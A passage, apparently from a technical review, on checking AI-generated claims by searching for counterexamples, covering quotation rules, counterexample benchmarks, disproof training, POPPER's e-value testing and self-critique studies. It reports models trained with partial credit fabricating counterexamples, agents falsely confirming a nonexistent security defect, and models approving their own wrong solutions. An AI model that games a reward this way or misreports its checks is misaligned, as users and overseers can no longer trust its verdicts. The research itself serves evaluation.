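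The harmful changes in CounterRefine show the same fault in ordinary text. In answer to a question about who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India, the draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed. The second search found evidence that Indira Gandhi's government was behind the promotion, and the system changed the answer to Indira Gandhi. For the founding date of a Colombian town, it replaced 1920 with 1958, the year the town became a municipality. In both cases the evidence was about a closely related fact and did not contradict the draft.

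A judge that reads the quotation can catch some of these mistakes, but not all. In the no-evidence test that included the vegan claim, Pavlíček and colleagues found that the two single judges and two versions of the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Those verdicts were not necessarily all unfounded, because a few of the passages taken from other claims may have been relevant to the claim being checked. Even so, requiring a genuine quotation did not reliably make the systems abstain.

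Selectively cut quotations, like the one about the two groups in the drug trial, also pass a matching test. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in AI search answers, lists omitting a critical qualifier among the ways an answer can distort a real source.

Asking for a better quotation may fix some of these failures. Zhang and colleagues took the claims whose quotations were incomplete and searched the same guideline sections again for passages that fully supported them. For claude-opus-5, this raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The model had usually had the necessary text in its input but quoted too little of it. This suggests that a program should request a fuller quotation before it voids a rejection, although the test used supporting quotations and nobody has run it on counterexamples.

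## How well do models find real counterexamples?

Under the quotation rule, a refutation check catches only the errors for which the model finds a counterexample. In early 2025, the best models rarely found one for a subtly wrong program. By late 2026, the best models had refuted well-known mathematical conjectures. Models are less reliable when a contradiction spans several parts of a text, or when no program can test the counterexamples they propose.

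Sinha and colleagues published the REFUTE benchmark in February 2025. It contains 324 incorrect programs submitted to Codeforces programming contests. For each one, the model reads the problem and the program, then writes code that prints a valid input for which the program gives a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model tested, found counterexamples for 8.6% of the programs with a plain prompt. Adding worked examples, the ability to run code and a random search strategy never raised its score above 9%. Judging by its contest rating, however, o3-mini could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch.

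The two figures are not quite comparable, because Sinha and colleagues estimated the second from the rating rather than measuring it. They also chose programs that were hard to break, giving priority to those that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant found a failing input, and removing 58 that random inputs broke within a minute. A typical bug would have been easier to expose. Still, even with a correct solution shown alongside the wrong one, o3-mini's success rate rose only to 9.3%.

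Many attempts also ended in a false counterexample. The researchers told four models to write their own simple reference solution and search for inputs on which it disagreed with the program being tested. About 35% of the searches returned an input that did not refute the program, usually because the reference solution was wrong. The researchers found these mistakes by using the benchmark's correct programs. A developer without a correct program would need another way to find them.

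### Counterexamples to published mathematics

The models in that study are now old, and newer models are much better at finding counterexamples in mathematics. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Count Ex Machina, 2026) lists ten notable conjectures that AI disproved in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which concerns when polynomial maps can be inverted, and Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The project, begun by Suvrit Sra of TU Munich, also includes more than 15 counterexamples to less famous problems. GPT Pro models found most of these over twelve months.

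One counterexample refutes a conjecture, which Sra posted online in 2017, that a certain alternating sum of inverse matrices is always positive. Sra had tested it numerically with four matrices, and it seemed to hold. It does hold for up to five, but GPT Pro found six 3-by-3 matrices for which it fails, and anyone can confirm this by adding up 63 terms in exact arithmetic. Another counterexample turned up while Sra and a model were trying to extend a proof from the first few cases to all cases.

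*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent preprints, so its results include failures as well as successes. The models had up to three rounds, and each later round included only the conjectures still unresolved. They proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures (35%) and proofs of 55. They found 49 of the 70 counterexamples in the first round, at a median cost of about a dollar per conjecture. A new call to the same model approved 84% of the proposed counterexamples and proofs, but no experts reviewed them. Even if all 70 counterexamples are correct, the share of false conjectures that the models refuted is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 200 are false.

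Some of the proposed counterexamples contradict a conjecture's wording but not its intended meaning. One was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The people who posed the conjectures probably assumed that such cases did not count. The prompts told the models to read each conjecture in its intended spirit, but a model that reviewed the results still attributed a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two rounds to imprecise wording. About 60% of the approved counterexamples from those rounds were standard examples that a specialist would try first.

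The opposite mistake is to ignore a condition that the conjecture does include. Count Ex Machina mentions a claimed disproof of a conjecture on Connes rigidity. The disproof reportedly fails because the AI used a group outside the conjecture's scope. In the notation of Sinha and colleagues, such an object x* does not satisfy H, so it does not refute the conjecture.

Both mistakes can occur when a checker quotes the source. Suppose the summary of the drug trial says, "Patients taking the drug took it for twelve weeks." A checker can quote the sentence about the eighteen patients who stopped early. The quotation is genuine and contradicts the claim as worded, but few readers would want the claim deleted.

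### Training models to find counterexamples

Developers can also train models for this task, but examples of false statements with known counterexamples are scarce. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, produced them by removing conditions from proved theorems. Take the theorem "Every prime number greater than 2 is odd". Without "greater than 2", it becomes "Every prime number is odd", which the number 2 refutes. Without "prime", it becomes "Every number greater than 2 is odd", which 4 refutes. If the original theorem has conditions H₁ and H₂ and conclusion C, and H₁ is removed, a counterexample is an x* for which

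H₂(x*) and not C(x*)

Such an x* must also violate H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would guarantee C(x*). For example, 2 is not greater than 2, and 4 is not prime. Li and colleagues used this fact to give partial credit during training. A model earned most of the reward for proving that a counterexample exists and a smaller part for proving that something violates the removed condition. The second proof is often easier, so the model could learn something from problems it could not yet solve.

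They produced about 575,000 candidate problems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Some may have no counterexample, since a theorem can remain true without one of its conditions. On 1,058 problems taken from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained system solved 222 on the first try, compared with 127 for the best existing model. The partial credit raised first-try success from about 43% to 49% on a separate set of problems.

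The 21% success rate on the textbook problems understates the ability to find counterexamples, because the system also had to write a formal proof, and some problems contained errors from their translation into Lean. The feedback could also reward a wrong counterexample. Lean confirms that some counterexample exists, but not that the proof uses the one the model proposed, and the model that wrote the proofs often did not use it.

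Training only on false statements can also make a model stop recognising true ones. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built SymCE, a set of 4,707 false statements in algebra and analysis, again made by removing conditions. Each comes with a small Python program that tests whether a proposed object meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to imitate 1,000 correct counterexamples. Its success rate on 201 new false statements rose from 30% to 35%, which could be due to chance. They also tested the model before and after this training on 347 true theorems, using the same kind of prompt. It correctly answered that no counterexample exists for 27% of them before training and for none afterwards, when it produced supposed counterexamples instead.

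The starting figure of 27% was low mainly because the original model often gave no verdict. When the researchers asked it directly whether each theorem was true or false, it labeled only 2.6% false, while the trained model labeled 70% false. The trained model had learned to produce answers that look like counterexamples, but not to check that they refute the statement. On the false statements, the share of its answers that met every condition but did not contradict the conclusion rose from 1% to 31%. The collapse occurred in all four training runs and with Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google.

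Further training by trial and error, with the Python programs as judges, repaired the damage, but how much depended on the reward. Zouak and colleagues compared two versions:

| Training | Counterexamples found for false statements | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Imitation, then partial credit | 49% | 33% |
| Imitation, then reward for the outcome only | 46% | 66% |

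With partial credit, the model received some reward for an object that met the conditions, even if it didn't refute the claim, and lost points for answering NONE. This encouraged it to propose an object every time. With the outcome-only reward, a failed attempt and NONE both scored zero, so the model had no incentive to guess when it was unsure. Neither version's training included true theorems.

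This suggests that a refutation check must let a model report that it found nothing without being penalized. In SymCE, a program could have rejected every fabricated counterexample, but a model trained in the same way to check summaries would send its weak objections to the conflict test, which depends on another model's judgement. However, the experiment covers only small models, and no one has repeated it with quotations.

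Zouak and colleagues also tested six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families on the 201 false statements. The models found valid counterexamples for 42% to 58% of the statements on the first attempt, so a check that relied on a single attempt would have wrongly accepted about half of them.

### Contradictions spread across a text

A source text can contradict a claim even when no single sentence in it does. Suppose the summary of the drug trial says, "Patients taking the drug had fewer attacks, an advantage that lasted until treatment ended." The first half is easy to confirm. To refute the second half, the checker has to combine the sentence saying that treatment lasted twelve weeks with the one saying that the groups did not differ by week twelve.

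In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models on claims whose most prominent part is correct but which contain an error elsewhere. They wrote about 200 such claims for each of three existing benchmarks, in which models check claims against clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. The wrong claims already in those benchmarks usually have an error in the most prominent part, such as a changed number or a reversed trend. Liu and colleagues asked the models to verify the claims and did not require quotations.

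Every model rejected fewer of the new claims on every benchmark. The decline ranged from 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on tables to about 27 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, where correct rejections fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. A model that correctly rejects ordinary wrong claims may therefore be checking only what stands out.

Liu and colleagues call this shortcut "salient-constraint checking". Performance may also have declined because the new contradictions are harder to work out. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently improve performance. It did improve when the researchers also explained how the facts fit together, and it came close to perfect on the reports and tables when they stated the resulting conclusion, which nearly gives away the answer. The models seem to have had trouble combining facts as well as deciding what to check.

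Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash either to accept a claim unless the evidence contradicted it, as the quotation rule does, or to accept it only if the evidence supported every part. The model accepted more wrong claims under the first, lenient instruction. Under the second, strict one, it caught more errors but rejected more true claims. Asking it to list the parts of the claim first made it more lenient under the lenient instruction and stricter under the strict one. Under the lenient instruction, splitting a claim may hide an error in how its parts fit together, since each part can look harmless on its own.

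### Counterexamples that no program can test

For some claims, a counterexample is entirely a matter of judgement. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play a game familiar to philosophers. One model call receives a definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun", and describes a case where the definition fails. Another call repairs the definition, and the cycle repeats. A good counterexample here is a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing, because poker is still a game.

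In one set of games, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs. The two researchers, three graduate students in philosophy, and Opus then rated 60 of these counterexamples. The people accepted 32% on average, and Opus accepted 60%. Opus was more lenient in 96 of its 108 disagreements with a person. For example, it accepted that children's make-believe without rules is a game, which four of the five people denied.

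People often disagreed with each other too. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance level. Opus's agreement with the majority of the raters was 0.42, so its judgements were far from random. Its main fault was accepting counterexamples too readily. It was also judging counterexamples it had written, and Drucker and Mahowald did not test whether a judge from another developer would have been stricter.

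Valid counterexamples became rarer as the definitions improved. By Opus's own lenient standard, 69% of the first objections were valid, but only 17% to 30% of the sixth to tenth. The researchers asked for a counterexample in every round, however good the definition had become. In 50-round games with three different models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. Many of the later repairs probably dealt with problems that did not exist.

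### Quotations, runs and proofs

The kinds of counterexample in these studies differ in how much a program can settle.

| Counterexample | What a program can establish | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted passage | The words occur in the source | Whether they contradict the claim |
| An input to a program | The output differs from that of a reference program | Whether the reference program is right |
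| A mathematical object with a formal proof | The formal statement is false | Whether the formal statement says what its author meant |
| An imagined case | Nothing | Whether the case is possible and contradicts the definition |

A counterexample that can be run or proved is stronger evidence than a quotation, because a program checks the contradiction directly. But stronger tests may catch fewer errors. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this by checking whether 1,527 mathematical statements that people or models had translated into Lean meant the same as the ordinary-language originals. Their tool searched for counterexamples to each Lean statement and for contradictions among its conditions, and tested whether each condition was needed.

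Using only counterexamples and contradictory conditions as warning signs, the tool flagged 47 statements, 45 of which annotators had labelled faulty. They had labelled the other two faithful, but both are false when n is 0, so these may not be real false alarms. The tool caught only about 5% of the roughly 920 faulty statements. Adding unnecessary conditions as a warning sign raised this to 8%, but 10 of the 85 statements it then flagged were labelled faithful.

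Most of the faulty statements are true, so the tool has no counterexample to find, but they are not the statements the authors intended. For example, "Every prime number greater than 10 is odd" would be a wrong translation of "Every prime number greater than 2 is odd", but no number refutes it. To expose the mistake, a checker has to compare the translation with the original. It could point out that only the original covers the number 7, but this requires understanding the ordinary-language version, which a proof checker cannot do.

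A language model that compared the two versions caught 87% of the faulty statements. About 87% of its flags were correct (calculated from the published precision for each group of statements). Its flags were much less reliable on graduate-level mathematics, where 40 of 78 were correct, compared with seven of eight for the tool's broader set of tests. Letting the tool's strict findings overrule the model changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better. Formal counterexamples are therefore a useful addition to a model's judgement, but would be a poor replacement for it here.

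*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system that combines written refutations with tests. Over 31 days, the system examined about 171 reports of possible security defects that language models had proposed. The claim in each case is that a defect exists, so refuting it spares the software's maintainers a false alarm. Some model calls produced arguments for each report and others produced arguments against it. In the first round, one refutation grounded in the code was enough to dismiss a report. This resembles the quotation rule, although the paper does not describe a program that checked whether the cited code existed.

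The reviewers dismissed about 79% of the reports. This figure does not measure accuracy, because Agarwal did not establish how many of the dismissed reports were correct. The reviewers unanimously rejected at least one real defect, which was recovered only after Agarwal intervened and an agent with a different task looked again. All the results come from one operator, who changed the procedure along the way and did not test its parts separately.

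The reviewers also made the opposite mistake. More than 80 agents endorsed a report of a nonexistent defect, and ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed it, all relying on the same false assumption. Another model call, which had not seen the discussion, then ran the software and found that the reported behaviour did not occur. Agarwal attributes the failure partly to a habit from reviewing the text of a technical standard, where reviewers can only reason about the wording because there is nothing to run. After this case, Agarwal made running a test a standard step before reporting a security defect.

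## What follows when no counterexample is found?

When a refutation search finds no counterexample, the claim may be true, the model may have missed the counterexample, or the source may not address the claim. Suppose the summary of the drug trial also states that a Swiss foundation paid for the study. The report has nothing about funding, so no quotation from it can contradict that statement, even if a model invented it. A check that accepts every claim it cannot refute will accept this one, however thorough the search.

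Claims that the source doesn't address can far outnumber contradictions. For *LLMpedia*, researchers had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims in a random sample against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. Deleting every contradicted claim would raise the supported share only to 69.2%. The unsettled share was higher for more obscure subjects, rising from 4% for those one link away from the starting article to 43% for those six links away. Many of the unsettled claims are probably true, because the model was nearly always right where Wikipedia settled the matter, but a refutation check cannot separate them from invented ones.

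Errors that escape refutation can be serious. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos from company filings. Their automated verifier marked between 1.2% and 1.8% of each agent's claims as contradicted by the filings and could not settle another 5% to 11%. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely noticed claims that presented events after the reporting period as established facts. No single sentence in the filings contradicts such a claim, so the verifier may label it "unverified" even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it.

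False claims of absence are much easier to refute. One of the agents, Codex, wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the filings. It made this claim about comparable sales growth in three sections of a memo on Home Depot. A single line in the earnings release refutes all three by giving the figure as 0.8%.

### How far a refutation check can go

Suppose a source supports 70 of 100 claims, contradicts 15 and does not address the other 15. A refutation check that catches 80% of the contradicted claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest would remove, on average, 12 contradicted claims, 3.5 supported ones and 0.75 unaddressed ones. Of the 83.75 claims it accepts, 66.5 would be supported, so the supported share would rise from 70% to about 79%. Even a perfect check, which would remove only the 15 contradicted claims, would raise the share to only about 82% (70 of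 85).

Bayes' rule shows how much confidence a claim deserves after it survives a check. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the check, d the share of false claims that the check rejects, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. The probability that a surviving claim is true is

p(1 − f) / [ p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d) ]

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a check that catches 60% of false claims raises the probability that a surviving claim is true to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. A check that catches only 10% leaves the probability at 0.8, because it rejects true and false claims equally often. If it caught fewer than 10%, a surviving claim would be slightly less likely to be true than before the check.

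A detection rate of 60% would be good. The commercial models tested on SymCE fell short of it on their first attempt, even though every false statement there had a counterexample. When claims are checked against a document, some false claims have no counterexample in it. If the source contradicts only half of the false claims, and the check rejects 80% of those and 10% of the rest, then the detection rate d is 0.45, and surviving the check raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.8 to 0.87. Running the check again on the same source adds little, since most of the invented details that the source doesn't contradict will survive every time.

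How much an empty search supports a claim depends on whether the source would contradict the claim if it were false. Minutes normally list everyone who attended. If a summary says Councillor Lee attended the meeting but the list omits Lee, the omission is strong evidence against the claim, and a developer could reasonably accept the list as a quoted counterexample. The drug report has no list of funders, so the absence of the Swiss foundation from the report is no evidence either way.

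### A test in which survival was informative

Surviving a test supports a claim more strongly when the test requires an exact result. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) applied such a test to the solutions that Llama 2 7B, a small language model, wrote for school-level maths problems. A program turned the steps of each solution into a formula, changed one number in the problem and calculated the answer that the formula predicted. The model then solved the changed problem from scratch. The original solution counted as supported if the model's new answer matched the prediction, and as refuted if it didn't.

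One problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, earning $18. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3 and arrived at $82. When the program raised the price to $5, the formula predicted $205, but the model answered $450. The correct answer was $45.

| Result of the test | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 (54.5%) | 95 (16.4%) |
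| Refuted | 122 (45.5%) | 484 (83.6%) |

Refutation was weak evidence that a solution was wrong, since it was 1.84 times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones. Support was 3.32 times as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones. These likelihood ratios measure how strongly each result should shift an opinion about whether a solution is correct. Overall, 31.6% of the solutions were correct, compared with 60.6% of the supported solutions and 20.1% of the refuted ones.

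Refutation was weak evidence because either the original solution could be wrong or the model could make a mistake on the changed problem, and it got only 28.6% of the changed problems right. Support required the formula and the model to arrive at the same number, which rarely happens by luck, although a wrong solution can gain support when the model repeats the same mistake. Hegde counted support in favour of a solution but never counted a refutation against one.

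Finding no counterexample in a document is not comparable to support in this test, where a solution earned support only by predicting the right number. The claim about the Swiss foundation passes a search of the drug report without predicting anything. Refutation is also weak for text if a checker often invents objections, but the degree of weakness may differ. Llama 2 7B solved only 28% of the original problems, and Hegde expects stronger models to produce fewer false refutations but did not test any.

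### Adding up several tests

Surviving several different tests should raise confidence further, but people can easily overestimate by how much. The tests may overlap, and someone who keeps testing until a good result appears will eventually get one by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that addresses these problems for scientific hypotheses such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a signalling molecule of the immune system). BlackSwan took its separation of suspecting and testing from POPPER.

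Despite its name, POPPER does not try to refute the hypothesis itself. It tries to refute the null hypothesis, which in this case is that the gene does not regulate interleukin-2. One model call picks something that would have to hold if the null hypothesis were true, for instance that the gene's activity is unrelated to the activity of other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. Another model call analyses data and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. A formula then converts the p-value into an e-value:

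e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here p is the p-value and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, which fits the published example, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. If α is 0.1, the product has to reach 10.

For ZAP70, the first test looked at physical interactions between proteins. It gave a p-value of 1, so the product stood at 0.5. The second test, on gene activity across tissues, gave 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78, well past 10. (This total is correct if the failed third test counts as a p-value of 1, which halves the product.)

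If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, and so does the product. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 no more than a tenth of the time. POPPER therefore accepts a hypothesis whose null is true with a probability of at most α, even though it decides after every test whether to run another. This guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Whatever a test tries to refute must follow from the null hypothesis.
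- Each e-value must average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything that earlier tests revealed. The model that designs a test therefore sees the names and descriptions of tables and columns but not the data.
- The decision to stop may depend only on data that POPPER has already used.

No theorem can ensure that a language model meets the first assumption. POPPER uses another model call to discard tests that are not relevant enough to the hypothesis. Removing that call raised the rate of wrong acceptances for interleukin-2 from 8% to 34%. With the call and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of hypotheses on three sets of shuffled data and accepted 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that the benchmarks treat as true. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it wrongly accepted 78% of hypotheses for interleukin-2, even though the mathematics was the same.

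Passing is much stronger evidence for a hypothesis than failing to pass is against it. For interleukin-2, POPPER accepted 58% of true hypotheses and 8% of false ones, a ratio of about seven to one. It left 92% of false hypotheses and 42% of true ones unaccepted, a ratio of only about two to one. Huang and colleagues therefore call an unaccepted hypothesis "unvalidated" rather than false. The method does not transfer easily to summaries, because searching for a contradicting sentence yields no p-value.

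### Who has to prove what

POPPER puts the burden of proof on the hypothesis, which stays unvalidated until the evidence is strong enough. The quotation rule shifts that burden to the objection, so a claim is not rejected unless the model can quote a counterexample. In BlackSwan, Oh and colleagues similarly let an action run unless the model confirms a suspicion.

*LLMpedia* never counts a missing mention as a refutation, which also protects claims from unproved objections. According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses missing mentions with refutations and inflates the number of false claims. The prompt illustrates the rule with three examples. A program also changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refutations. Some confusion may remain, since a person who reviewed 99 verdicts, 33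 of each kind, considered only 24 claims refuted. The rule determines only the label, so a developer still has to decide whether to keep an "insufficient" claim in the text.

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, suggests having Claude review its own draft, look for a direct quotation to support each claim and remove any claim without one, leaving empty brackets in its place. This check would delete the Swiss foundation from the summary. In the example of 100 claims, a perfect version of the check would keep the 70 supported claims and remove the other 30.

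The rule can delete a lot of sound text because models often quote too little. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, applying it strictly to claude-opus-5's clinical answers would have deleted 414 of 658 claims, including 316 for which a second search found full support. Most models improved, to varying degrees, when told to quote support for every point in a claim.

The same study shows that a search for contradictions might find little in such answers. Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims came with at least one accurate quotation. The quotations did not fully support 3,145 of these claims, but they contradicted only two. Contradictions were bound to be rare, since the models had picked the quotations to back up their own claims. Still, the quotations typically fell short because the claim added a detail they did not cover, and a refutation check would find no passage in them to quote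 against such a detail.

A support rule has its own weakness in handling true claims of absence. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing legal answers, treats them as an unsolved edge case because there may be no passage to cite. A refutation check suits such claims better, since supporting "Nobody at the meeting objected to the repair" would require a checker to cite the entire minutes.

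Developers can also keep undecided claims separate. *VeriFact* (2025) checks AI-written clinical text against patient records and labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". It reports the share of statements with each label and the reasons for the labels, so a clinician can see which statements still need attention.

### Judges that avoid the undecided verdict

Separate labels help only if judges use them, and *Cherry-pick Override* found that models often don't. Four recent models judged claims from AVeriTeC and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". They still chose "supports" or "refutes" 9% to 29% of the time on 35 claims for which the annotators had found too little evidence, and 21% to 48% of the time on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The prompt encouraged the "conflicting" label with detailed instructions and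 three examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, the rate on conflicting evidence rose to between 59% and 64%.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N95 mask use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

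Asking for quotations would probably not fix this. In a fresh conversation, the models had to state whether the evidence contained both support and refutation and to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The models could identify the conflict even though their original verdicts did not reflect it. The exact rates are uncertain, because nobody has independently checked AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels and 35 claims is a small sample. It seems safer to have a program assign the undecided verdict whenever neither search returns a valid quotation than to rely on a judge to choose it.

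### Untraced does not mean false

Treating an undecided claim as false is the opposite mistake. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compares numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the files from the agents' experiments. Its program certifies a number if the value appears in a result file and the words around it identify the result that the paper describes. Human annotators checked 211 of the numbers and found that 78 of the 85 certified numbers came from the right result, as did 80 of the 126 uncertified ones. Deleting every uncertified number would therefore have removed more sound numbers than unsound ones.

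The program missed some sound numbers because a sentence reported several figures at once, which weakened the match between its wording and the file. It missed others because a log line with a generic label matched better than the correct entry.

A looser test would accept most of the unsupported numbers. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported 1.57 as a measure of computational overhead, but the files contained that value only as a running time in seconds. A check of whether a number occurs anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

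A language model did better than this simple check. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same excerpts as the annotators and accepted 95% of the sound numbers and 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. If those rates applied to the example of 100 claims, it would accept about 77, of which 86% would have support, compared with the 82% that a perfect refutation check can reach. Rates for numbers in research papers may not hold for other claims, however. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the program certify the claims it can, then using a language model to sort the rest before sending them to a person.

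### Choosing a rule

What to do with an undecided claim depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let q be the probability that the claim is false, A the harm from accepting a false claim, and L the loss from deleting a true one. Keeping the claim costs qA on average and deleting it costs (1 − q)L, so deletion is better if

q > L / (A + L)

If including a false claim in a medical summary does nine times as much harm as leaving out a true one, it is better to delete any claim with more than a 10% chance of being false. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a claim should stay unless it is more likely false than true.

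A different threshold applies if a program replaces rejected work with a new attempt. Hegde showed that this raises accuracy only if the share of rejections that are justified exceeds D / (R + D), where R is the share of wrong answers that a new attempt corrects and D is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. In this experiment, a separate detector rejected solutions after looking for faults within each one. New attempts corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers and made 74.6% of the correct ones wrong, so about 86% of the rejections had to be justified. Only 80% of the refutations were justified in the test with changed numbers, so replacing every refuted solution would probably have lowered accuracy.

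The table applies this reasoning to some common uses.

| Use | Accept if | Reject if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a document | Quotations support every part of the claim | A quotation contradicts it | Delete the claim |
| Article based on general knowledge | A source supports the claim | A source contradicts it | Search further or mark it as unverified |
| Review of work that is mostly correct | No objection has proof | An objection cites a broken requirement or a failed test | Accept the work |
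| Payment or other action that is hard to undo | Observations dismiss every serious suspicion | Observations confirm a suspicion | Ask the user |
| Claim that something is absent | A search of a complete record finds no instance | A quotation shows an instance | Leave it undecided |

Summaries are the clearest case for requiring support. A summary should contain only what is in the document, so the sentence about the Swiss foundation does not belong there even if one did pay for the trial. In an encyclopedia article, a true statement is still useful when one source omits it. For payments, the rule in the table is stricter than BlackSwan's and would interrupt the user more often. It can apply only to suspicions that the agent can settle before paying, which excludes a possible network failure during the payment.

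The refutation search is still necessary when support is required. Suppose the summary of the drug trial claims, "Patients taking the drug had fewer attacks than the others." A checker can find nearly the same words in the report and approve the claim. Only a search for contrary evidence would lead it to the rest of the sentence, according to which the two groups no longer differed by week twelve.

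## How does it compare with self-critique and chain-of-verification?

Self-critique and chain-of-verification are older ways of getting a model to catch its own mistakes, and neither requires the model to provide a quotation before it rejects a claim. In self-critique, the model reviews its answer and rewrites it. In chain-of-verification, the model writes questions about its draft, answers them separately and then rewrites the draft. The studies of these methods do not compare them with a quotation rule on the same errors. The closest comparison, from chemistry, suggests that access to reliable data matters more than the wording of the question.

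### Self-critique

The best-known version is *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in which one model does everything:

1. Write a draft.
2. Comment on the draft, naming the phrases to change and how to change them.
3. Rewrite the draft, with all earlier drafts and comments still in the prompt.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the comments ask for nothing more, for at most four rounds.

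Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The method worked best when the fault was visible in the text, as with a dull reply or a missing keyword. Raters preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its original ones 74.6% of the time.

Self-Refine, the self-critique method tested by Madaan and colleagues, barely improved GPT-4's maths score, which went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's comment on 94% of its maths solutions was "everything looks good", although a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong solutions. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

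In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-critique without outside help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
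|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the answer key is used to keep the model from revising correct answers, its score can't fall. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction used the key this way. Without it, GPT-3.5 often replaced correct answers to the common-sense questions with wrong ones, probably because the wrong options also looked relevant.

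Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine experiments, where the review prompt described the task more fully than the initial prompt did. The task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and self-critique had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When the researchers put the full instructions in the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1%.

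These models are old, and current ones often check their work while they reason. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four small open models. On school maths problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models among them still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though their written reasoning ended in a wrong result.

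The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. When their reasoning went wrong without interference, the final answer was correct in at most about 11% of cases (calculated from the published shares). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model's own mistakes tend to occur on questions it finds hard, while the inserted ones were mostly on questions it could solve. It also leaves out mistakes that a model corrected midway through its reasoning. Still, a model's success at spotting inserted mistakes is weak evidence of how well it will spot its own.

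### Chain-of-verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a request for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts an answer, which includes Hillary Clinton.
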